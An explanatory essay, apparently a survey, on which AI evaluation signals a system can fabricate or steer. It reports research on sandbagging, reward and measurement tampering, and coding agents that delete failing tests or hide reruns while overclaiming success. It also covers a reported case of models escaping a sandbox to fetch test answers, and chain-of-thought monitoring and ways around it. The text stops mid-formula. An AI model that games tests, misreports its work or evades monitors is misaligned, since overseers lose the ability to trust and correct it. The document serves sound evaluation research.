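# Which evaluation signals an AI system cannot fabricate or influence

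## What an evaluation signal is and where a system can reach it

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Companies evaluate their models before releasing them, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own tests. The results influence whether a company releases a model and which safeguards it adds. Evaluators don't observe ability directly, and they observe alignment, which is how far a system's aims and conduct fit what people intend for it, even less directly. They rely on signals, which are any observations that serve as evidence about the system, such as an answer, a test result, a log, or an event months later. The ground truth is the fact that a signal is meant to indicate.

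The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the research, judges current methods unreliable for assessing both what models can do and how they tend to behave. One weakness it lists is that models can perform worse in tests than in other settings. Unlike a bridge that an engineer measures, an AI system writes some of the evidence about itself and can influence much of the rest.

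### From fact to score

A case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows where that influence comes in. The paper studies real conversations between software developers and coding agents (AI models that edit files and run commands on their own). In this case, a user's program was failing with errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before the program looks for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new code called a routine that threw away every database instruction because each chunk began with a comment.

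Any signal about that repair passes through five steps. The first is the fact of whether the tables exist after a restart. An instrument, such as an automatic test, a monitoring program or a user looking at a screen, checks that fact and leaves a record, such as a line in a log. A grader (a program, a model or a person) reads the record and produces a score, which may be as simple as "fixed" or "not fixed".

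A system can influence the signal at each step. It can influence the fact being measured, as when a coding agent writes code that passes the test without repairing the fault, or when a model deliberately underperforms in an ability test, which researchers call sandbagging. It can also interfere with the instrument. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) examines this using thousands of short programs in which a diamond starts in a vault, a "robber" may take it, and three measurements check whether it is still there. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements still come out positive, because other code has put a lookalike in the vault or replaced the routines that describe its contents, so using three instruments is no safer than using one if the same code can reach them all.

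When the system writes the record itself, as the database agent did, the record is the easiest place to influence the signal. A system can also influence the grader. Yang and colleagues describe a model, trained to simulate the output of software tools, that learned to insert assurances of success into that output. Its scores from a model judge (a language model that grades) rose, but its accuracy did not. Finally, a system may change the score itself. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes measurement tampering, which acts on sensors and data collection, from reward tampering, which acts on the process that calculates the score. Theorists draw these routes as causal diagrams.

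A system can interfere with an evaluation signal in two ways. It *fabricates* when it makes the record contain something the fact does not support. Fabrication happens after the fact has occurred, usually at the instrument or the record, though forging a verdict or score also counts because each is itself a record. A system *steers* when it changes the fact, or changes which facts anyone observes, so that a true record gives the score it wants. The usual defences work against only one of these. If a model sandbags, for example, a tamper-proof log will accurately record a misleadingly low score.

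Four questions then apply to any signal:

1. Who produces the fact?
2. Who keeps the record?
3. What could the system change on the way from fact to score?
4. If the signal is sound, what does it tell an evaluator about alignment?

### One repair, five signals

Suppose the user had not restarted the server. To find out whether the repair worked, an evaluator could start with the agent's own claim. The agent writes that claim itself and can get it wrong without any special access. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from randomly sampled sessions against the records of the work and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. That figure includes honest overconfidence as well as any deliberate deception.

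The transcript is better evidence, because the software that runs the agent writes it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) used transcripts to check agents' claims. The study asked twelve models to review sets of files and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete runs were misleading. About half of the incomplete runs ended in an explicit claim of a complete review, and in most of the others the agent didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

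So a transcript can show that an agent skipped work, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the work succeeded. In the database case, the transcript contained a real edit to the code, and the failure only became visible after a restart. The agent also chooses which commands to run, and therefore which results the transcript contains.

A test suite run on the agent's own machine at least runs the repaired program. But an agent with permission to edit the program can often edit the tests too, and Roger and colleagues use this as their everyday example of tampering. Rerunning the code on a separate machine with a clean copy of the tests prevents this, but it doesn't help when the tests check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a set of programming tasks from real software, discarded 33 tasks for this reason. In one, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache (a store of data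 for quick reuse), so a read function that always returned "false" and a write function that did nothing would pass on any machine.

Such a gap can also arise without bad intent. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a bug in the web framework Django for which the developers' tests check the output of one function but never run the link-processing code that depends on it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) makes the general point that a correct fix must pass these tests, but passing them does not prove that a fix is correct. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three older systems in which an average of 7.8% of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong.

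The remaining signal is users' crash reports six months later. Users produce the crashes by running the program, somebody else keeps the record, and the agent can influence the result only through the code it wrote. For this one repair, a report of the same missing-table error would show that it had failed. Crash reports are harder to interpret across many repairs, and the closest public data track bug fixes instead. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects and found that within 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines agents wrote, compared with 2.7% of the lines people wrote. The study identified agents' work by the signatures on each change, so some of the code it counted as human had AI help too. Also, not every line that a fix changes was faulty.

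Other studies do not find the gap. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that had caused the bugs and found no link between agents' contributions and a higher risk of defects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that, in one company, a fix by the same author followed an AI-labelled change within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than it followed other changes. But a new feature also followed 4.8 points more often, and the difference between these two increases could not be distinguished from zero. A signal's distance from the agent protects it from forgery, but over six months other events also affect it.

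On the fourth question, a failed rerun or a crash report in this example shows that the repair was bad, which is a fact about the agent's ability or care. The evidence about alignment is the mismatch between what the agent claimed and what it had grounds to believe. An evaluator can see this mismatch only by comparing the claim with a signal the agent did not write.

### What "cannot" means

A separate machine is out of reach only for a system that lacks the access or skill to reach it. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, while being tested for hacking ability in an isolated environment, had obtained the test's solutions from the production database of another company, Hugging Face. The isolation would presumably have stopped a weaker model. A claim that a system cannot change a signal therefore applies only to a particular system with particular permissions, skills and time,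 and may stop being true when any of those change.

A system's permissions can also grow without a break-in. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines. If agents also come to sort the incoming crash reports, they will keep the record of crashes, even though the crashes themselves will still come from users.

### Ability, conduct and disposition

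An evaluation signal can bear on a system's ability, conduct or disposition. Ability is what the system can do when it tries. Conduct is what it did in an observed situation. Disposition is what it tends to do across situations, including those nobody has observed. A claim that a system is aligned is mostly about disposition. Much of the literature calls ability "capability" and disposition "propensity".

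The two even call for different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out. A standard model from psychological testing gives the chance of success on a task as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \quad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the task's difficulty and $a$ the sharpness of the transition. More ability never hurts. With a propensity such as risk aversion, too much and too little can both cause failure, so they multiply two such curves to get a hill:

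$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

A model is likely to succeed at a task when its propensity $\theta$ lies between the task's lower limit $b_l$ and upper limit $b_u$. Suppose a model has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight propensity to pick red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong one does. Estimates of a model's propensity from one benchmark predicted its behaviour on tasks outside it, so propensities can be measured to some degree.

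But the pots example has a right answer, and the model has no reason to hide its taste in colours. When the stakes are higher, a model's conduct can vary sharply with the conditions of the test. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how often models reached for dangerous tools. Models with low rates in standard tests, such as OpenAI's o3 at 2.2% and o4-mini at 7.8%, showed much higher rates under pressure, up to 59.3%. Each rate is a sample of the model's conduct rather than a direct measure of its disposition.

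A mathematics exam has an answer key that exists independently of whoever takes it. No such key exists for a system's disposition, because the ground truth includes what the system would do in situations that have not happened, some of which no evaluator can stage. Of the nine evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the one for ability scores answers against a key, while four score only the model's own response.

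Looking inside the model does not supply the answer key either. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a deception detector needs testing on examples that people can confidently label deceptive or honest, and that such examples of strategic deception do not yet exist. If researchers train a model to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears, for example, its outputs could come from a plan to mislead someone or from something closer to a conditioned reflex.

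Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ now stand for two hypotheses about a model's disposition, and $P_\theta(D)$ for the probability that a given test produces data $D$ if $\theta$ is true. If $P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$ for every possible $D$, no amount of data from that test can distinguish $\theta$ from $\theta'$. This can happen whenever a model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. The ability to detect such cues is called evaluation awareness. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied when prompts carried explicit signs of evaluation and behaved differently when they did not. This proves that such models are possible, but not how common they are. Bad behaviour in a test can still rule out some dispositions, even though good behaviour is consistent with many.

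### Hubinger's argument

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) defines a capabilities evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task if it tried, and an alignment evaluation as a test of when it would try. He then asks what an evaluator has to assume before trusting each kind of test.

The simplest method is to give the model questions and read its answers. Nothing penalises a wrong answer, so a model that recognises the test can give whichever answer suits it, and the evaluator must assume that the model is not gaming the test. A more reliable method is to train the model on the task before testing it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, should remove deliberate failure unless the model never makes a successful attempt, which leaves nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. Training on ready-made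 correct examples prevents it, because the model does not generate its own training data. The remaining risk is gradient hacking, where a model arranges its own thinking so that training fails to change it as intended. Hubinger expects this to stay difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

Training a model to do something shows whether it can, but removes the evidence of whether it would have done so unprompted. The more robust methods therefore work only for testing ability, and tests of alignment have to rely on the method that is easiest to game.

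Later experiments support the part about ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which secretly underperformed, and a second team tried to identify those models. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability in every sandbagging model, while prompting did not do so reliably. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that specially trained models could resist reinforcement learning, but that training on examples quickly recovered the suppressed ability. These are artificial cases, and Taylor and colleagues warn that the ability may be harder to recover in a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Even when the second team could train the models, it classified only two of the five correctly, partly because training also improved some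 honest models.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* objects that Hubinger worries about too exotic a failure. Training on examples may fall short for what the paper calls "more boring" reasons. A model may do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating people, or it may need more examples than anyone has. This seems right, and it weakens the tests most where human demonstrations are scarce and a model's ability matters most.

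For alignment, Hubinger puts his hope in a different kind of test, which measures how well researchers understand what goes on inside a model. His post has an entry for the key assumption behind each kind of evaluation, but the entry for this kind is three question marks.

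## The theory of systems that can affect their own scores

An agent that could edit its own tests may leave them alone if it has nothing to gain. Researchers have tried to work out from a system's design when it would gain by interfering with its score. Much of this theory is by Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and various co-authors. It is mostly about reinforcement learning agents, which training pushes towards whatever actions earn the most reward, so the reward serves as the score.

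### Causal influence diagrams

The main tool is the causal influence diagram, which represents a decision as nodes connected by arrows. The arrows show cause and effect and never form a loop. A decision node, usually a square, represents something the agent chooses. A utility node, usually a diamond, represents a quantity the agent tries to maximize. Chance nodes, usually circles, represent all other relevant variables.

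*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. Physical activity is a chance node with arrows to both fitness and the step count on the user's tracker. Dotted arrows show the information available to the agent when it chooses. One runs from the step count to the decision, because the program receives the step count but has no direct measure of physical activity.

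In a diagram with a single decision $D$, there is a simple test for whether the agent could have a reason to control some variable $X$. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that such an incentive is possible if and only if the arrows lead from the decision through $X$ to a utility node $U$:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

Each dashed arrow may cover several steps. This result relies on a definition of when an agent has an incentive to control $X$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while everything else followed from the agent's real decision. The agent has an incentive to control $X$ if, given what it observes, $\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$ under every optimal policy, where a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In other words, the agent's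 influence on $X$ affects its utility.

Take a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the diagram contains the path

$$\text{posts} \rightarrow \text{opinions} \rightarrow \text{clicks}.$$

The system may therefore gain by changing the user's opinions, perhaps because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The new diagram has arrows from posts and original preferences to predicted clicks. Posts still change opinions, but no arrow leads from opinions to the reward. The redesign fails if the predictions reflect the effect of earlier posts, so the prediction model has to estimate clicks on each post as if the user had seen no others.

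This redesign removes the arrow from $X$ to $U$, so the system can still sway opinions but gains nothing by doing so. Removing the arrow from $D$ to $X$ would also break the path. Rerunning a coding agent's work on a separate machine removes the arrow from the agent's commands to the test files. It keeps the path from the commands through the repaired program to the test result, as it should.

If the diagram is correct, a missing path proves that there is no incentive, but a path that is present shows only that an incentive could exist, because the probabilities might make the path useless to the agent. The diagrams don't show which of two incentives is stronger, and an agent with no incentive to change a variable may still change it as a side effect. Whoever draws the diagram also has to know which arrows to include, which is easy for a designed reward and much harder for a capable agent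 that may find a route nobody thought of.

Researchers have also used the method outside recommendation systems. Everitt and colleagues applied it to question-answering systems whose answers influence the events they predict, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses it to study how to get a model to report what it knows.

### Tampering with the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw such diagrams for an agent that can interfere with its own reward process. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns observations into reward, for example by writing its own software update so that it always gets the maximum reward. In input tampering, the agent changes the observations instead, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its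 destination. Both resemble fabrication. The analysis does not cover most forms of steering, because it excludes agents that get a high score from a badly written but intact reward function.

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at any time is

$$R = \theta_{d} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{r} \times (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

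The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so $\theta_d = 1$ and $\theta_r = -1$. The agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the values. The agent can also flip each value itself by standing on a particular tile. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets both values to 1 and collects everything.

One defence is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. It then gains nothing directly by rewriting the function. But if the agent expects to follow a different function later, it has a reason to prevent the change. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The proposed fix is to have the agent plan as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions, even though it may not. This agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended.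 The result assumes that the reward function affects only the agent's own choices. If other people can see the function, for example, the agent may gain by changing it to look more cooperative.

Another defence is to have the agent pursue what the user intends, which it can't change, and treat the user's feedback only as evidence of those intentions. The agent then has no incentive to influence the feedback except to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, though it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. The harder problem is that the designer has to specify how feedback relates to intentions, including feedback the agent has tampered with. The agent can't learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intentions.

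Input tampering needs a different remedy. In a second grid, the agent sees only nearby tiles and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations can account for the agent having fetched the pictures. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. However, the function that guarantees this rewards only that exact way of acting, and anyone who knew that way of acting could program it directly instead.

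Their more promising suggestion is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent with pictures on its lens still needs an accurate model of the world to predict what it will see next, so its beliefs may represent where the real diamonds are. A reward function that decodes those beliefs correctly won't count the fake diamonds, but the agent could exploit any decoding errors. For a language model, this would mean interpreting its activations.

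### Learning from a corrupted signal

These designs try to remove the motive for tampering. An earlier paper asks what anyone can learn from a reward signal that may already be wrong, whatever the cause. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state $s$ of the world a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ between 0 and 1. The agent observes only

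$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)),$$

where $C_s$ describes how that state distorts the reward. If a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, for instance, $C_s$ turns every true reward there into a 1.

Their impossibility theorem shows that if any true reward function and any distortion are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Regret is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the facts. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward is $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and the distortion undoes the reversal. Both worlds produce identical observations, so the agent behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds over $t$ steps add up to $t$.

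The assumption is extreme, since it allows the signal to have no connection with the truth. But even when only a few states are corrupted, an agent that tries to maximise true reward can still end up with nearly the worst possible regret. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so its only evidence about the shower comes from the sensor that fails there.

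Feedback about other states helps because the distortion depends on where the agent receives a report, not on which state the report describes. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. If the reports received in both states agree that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the reports must be true, because any other values would require both states to be corrupt. If the agent received reports about each state only in that state, three of the four possible combinations of values would remain possible.

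More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state from a safe state, or from more than $2q$ states of which at most $q$ are corrupt. In the second case, the majority is always right. Without some such limit, learning the true rewards is again impossible, because no evidence can distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same way. In the diamond vault, all three measurements could be corrupt at once, so a majority vote would not have helped.

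*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, receives a supervisor's approval score for the other, and learns only from that score. If the action it carries out inflates the score, the increase goes to the other action, so on average training does not favour tampering. The guarantee requires the increase to be the same for every rated action, so it would not cover an agent that could raise the score of one chosen action.

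In a three-dimensional game where agents could push the blocks that stored their feedback, standard reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes. The two decoupled agents tampered in 6% and 12%. Much of the improvement came from approval itself, since agents that used it without decoupling tampered in 18% and 26%. The supervisor in this experiment was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and human approval would be less reliable. Adding a penalty for detected tampering to standard training didn't help. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, often undetected.

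Approval works partly because the agent no longer plans for later rewards. *MONA* (2025) builds on this and uses the path criterion to prove that such an agent has an incentive to control only the state and rewards of the current step. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward.

### When the record is true

Suppose an evaluator solves all of this and obtains a complete, accurate record of everything a model does in a test. The record may still not settle what the model is disposed to do. Santos-Grueiro proves this under three assumptions:

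1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The model may behave differently depending on cues that go with being tested.
3. Two hypotheses about its disposition agree in every tested situation and differ in some others.

Two such hypotheses are normatively indistinguishable, meaning that they attribute different aims or norms to the model but no data from the test can tell them apart. The probability of any transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's moves, so two hypotheses that agree on each of the model's moves agree on the whole transcript. The third assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the result's importance depends on whether that assumption holds for real models. A simulated example shows how it could. Agents cross a grid with deadly lava, and in tests the bridges always have guardrails.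 One agent is careful everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 test episodes each, they failed at almost the same rate, 0.009% and 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of episodes and the other in 48.381%.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can diverge:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

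Here $R$ is whether the model is in a test or in real use, $Z$ is what it can observe, and $I(Z;R)$ is how much information $Z$ carries about $R$. $V$ is the most that the probability of any behaviour can differ between the two settings. If $I(Z;R)$ is 0.02 nats (a coin flip carries about 0.69), $V$ is at most 20 percentage points. More realistic tests lower this limit, but getting it down to one percentage point requires cutting the information to 0.00005 nats. Even then, a model could do something disastrous in one real conversation in a thousand.

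The theorem does not make tests useless or show that well-behaved models are deceptive. When prompts signalled testing or real use in different words, the language model that Santos-Grueiro trained to switch its behaviour gave the intended response in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs did not follow the required format. An evaluator who reworded the prompts would have noticed that something was wrong. The theorem also covers only inputs and outputs, so evidence from activations might distinguish two models that behave alike but compute their answers differently.

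However, the proof does not depend on the record being false. Even an unforgeable log may fail to identify a model's disposition, because the model can produce the same log for different reasons. The mirror-world argument still applies, but the uncertainty is now in the behaviour itself rather than in how it was recorded.

Accurate records still matter for deterrence. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that if an agent gains more from a violation than it loses by erasing the evidence, no penalty or frequency of random audits will deter every kind of agent.

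### From reward maximisers to language models

Most of these results describe an agent that maximises a known reward. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, but a model that earned reward for some behaviour in training does not necessarily value reward itself. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates the path criterion, which concerns whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling a variable, from an agent's intention, which concerns why it chose the policy it has. A model could have a path to its grader's files and never use it because nothing in its training led it to.

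Even for simple agents, the reward does not fully determine what training produces. Uesato and colleagues found that leaving out one statistical correction raised a decoupled agent's tampering rate from 12% to 19%, even though the feedback was the same.

The most direct evidence on language models comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal. To get around this indistinguishability problem, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents that made them believe the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The two kinds of model should then behave differently.

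The tendency to side with the grader grew during reinforcement learning. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33% in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86% in a version the researchers had trained to reward-hack. Language models seem to pursue reward to some extent, but not exclusively, and more reinforcement learning may bring them closer to the pure reward maximisers in the theory.

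Applying the path criterion requires drawing the utility node $U$. The designer of a recommendation system can do this because the designer chose the reward, but an evaluator testing a language model's alignment doesn't yet know the model's aims, which are what the test is supposed to find out. A defence that removes the arrow from $X$ to $U$ therefore works only if the evaluator is right about $U$. Removing the arrow from $D$ to $X$ works whatever the model's aims are, since a system can't falsify a record that none of its actions can reach. However, Everitt and colleagues trust this kind of defence least in the long run, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most attempts to isolate or encrypt its reward process.

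## Self-reports, written reasoning and logs

Writing is one of a language model's actions, so no evaluator can close the path from $D$ to $X$ when the signal is the model's own text. The text is only as reliable as whatever makes it match the facts. Evaluators use it anyway because it is easy to collect and is often the only account of why a system did something. It includes, roughly from easiest to hardest to fabricate, a model's answers about itself, its summaries of finished work, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts) and the transcript (the stored record of what an agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned).

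Bayes' rule shows how much such a text is worth. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that a system is aligned and $s$ the text it wrote. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid s)}{P(\text{not } A \mid s)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(s \mid A)}{P(s \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely an aligned system and a misaligned one would be to write $s$. If both are equally likely to write it, the fraction is 1 and the evaluator has learned nothing about whether the system is aligned, however sincere the text sounds.

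### Answers about itself

When someone asks a language model whether it would resist being shut down, the model produces its answer the same way as any other text. It calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. Training on human writing, and then on examples of how an assistant should reply, shapes those probabilities. This procedure doesn't require the model to check any fact about itself. It may answer that it would accept shutdown because that is true, because its developer trained it to say so, or because it has a reason to hide the truth. The answer is the same in each case, so the fraction is close to 1.

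Evaluators can check a model's answers to some questions about itself. RealityTest (2026), a benchmark from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It bases its questions on how real users probe a system's identity, in five languages and in both text and speech. The evaluator knows that the system is an AI, so a false answer is easy to mark. But passing only shows that the model was honest about a fact the evaluator already knew. Nobody has the correct answers to questions about the model's aims, so nothing penalises a false reply, which is Hubinger's objection.

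An unprompted admission, such as a model reporting that it skipped half of a task, is more informative because a model trying to look good would be less likely to make it. Admissions still need checking, since a model may also agree with an accusation merely because it was asked a leading question.

### Summaries of finished work

An agent that summarises its work has a better basis for its answer, because the commands it ran and their results are usually still in the text it is working from. The agent can still misreport them.

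Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI applied this to hard research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gains. That fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the method's slower training and removed improvements that fell outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

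Both agents struggled to make progress and then reran almost identical training runs, which can substantially raise the best score by chance alone. If a method does nothing and the noise between runs is normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The write-ups gave a better impression. Sol's left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only briefly, for some of its measures.

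Both write-ups also overstated how new their methods were. They explained at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind the methods. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, did something similar. GPT-6 Astra built its method on a partial copy of the human technique without saying so, and Fable 5.1 presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score.

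Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The runs happened and got the reported scores, but the agents influenced which results a reader would see, which is closer to steering than to fabrication. Checking each reported number against its log would not have exposed this, so an evaluator also needs the logs of the runs that the agent didn't report.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) measured how often agents oversold their work in about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. Zhang counted an agent as overselling when it presented its work as more complete or better verified than the transcript supported, and called a case severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions and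 0.1% of Transluce's.

These rates are far below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, mainly because that figure covers any false or unsupported claim, and most of these are presumably neither blatant nor harmful. Zhang's figures also depend on a language model that graded the transcripts, using a rubric that Claude Fable drafted and people revised. The gap between 1.8% and 0.1% shows that the rate depends heavily on whose sessions a study samples.

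In one of Zhang's examples, a developer asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent deleted one that was failing, then reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests. Just before writing this summary, it had noted in its reasoning that it had removed the test. Epoch AI found the same pattern in the transcripts of two agents. Both had recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating deliberately, confused or incoherent, but the recorded reasoning makes it hard to believe that they were simply ignorant, at least about the reruns.

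### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

In both studies the chain of thought revealed more than the summary. There is reason to expect it to reveal at least some of the model's reasoning because of how a transformer, the standard design for language models, does its calculations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading the chain of thought on this.

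A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. The result of a calculation near the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again. With $L$ layers, a model that answers immediately can therefore perform at most $L$ steps that each depend on the one before. If it writes $n$ tokens of reasoning first, the limit rises to

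$$(n+1)L$$

For a model with 100 layers, a thousand tokens of reasoning raise the limit on dependent steps from 100 to 100,100. The text serves as working memory, and any long enough chain of thinking has to pass through it.

The argument for safety also assumes that a model would probably need elaborate planning to cause severe harm. Korbak and colleagues observe that the more severe risks, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, typically require advanced capabilities. If the model has to do its planning in the text, a reader has a chance of finding the plan before the model acts.

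*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested whether a model's reasoning reveals the effect of a deliberate intervention, how the model reached its result, or some property of that result. It found that monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than those that saw only the actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually more revealing. Most leading models could be monitored fairly easily this way, though not perfectly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reaches the same conclusion about reading reasoning, but warns that changes in training methods, data or scale could undermine this kind of monitoring.

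The structural argument has two gaps. It shows that long reasoning must leave some trace in the text, but the trace does not have to mean what an ordinary reader would think. It also covers only reasoning too long for a model to do without writing it out. A model may need pages of reasoning to plan an attack, but it does not need them to leave the reruns out of a write-up.

A chain of thought is also model output, so Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to it. Tests cannot distinguish a model that behaves well and writes innocent reasoning in every test from one that is innocent. The chain of thought is still useful because a model with bad aims might be unable to keep this up, if it needs the text for its real work or cannot control what it writes. Researchers now measure both how much models need the text and how well they can control it.

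### Reasoning without text

Researchers test how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down by giving it problems and having it state only the answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report published on 2 December, tracked this ability among others. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article about the report, the researchers used mathematics problems and rated their difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested.

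Both times are estimates of difficulty, and they are for mathematics problems, which are self-contained. Forty minutes of such work is much less than the planning needed for an operation that lasts several days, but it is more than enough for deciding to misreport a result. The increase from 6 to 40 minutes also matters for anyone who relies on the structural argument, because the newer models need written reasoning for considerably fewer tasks than the earlier ones did.

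Why is the ability growing? OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from November, connects it with the model's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

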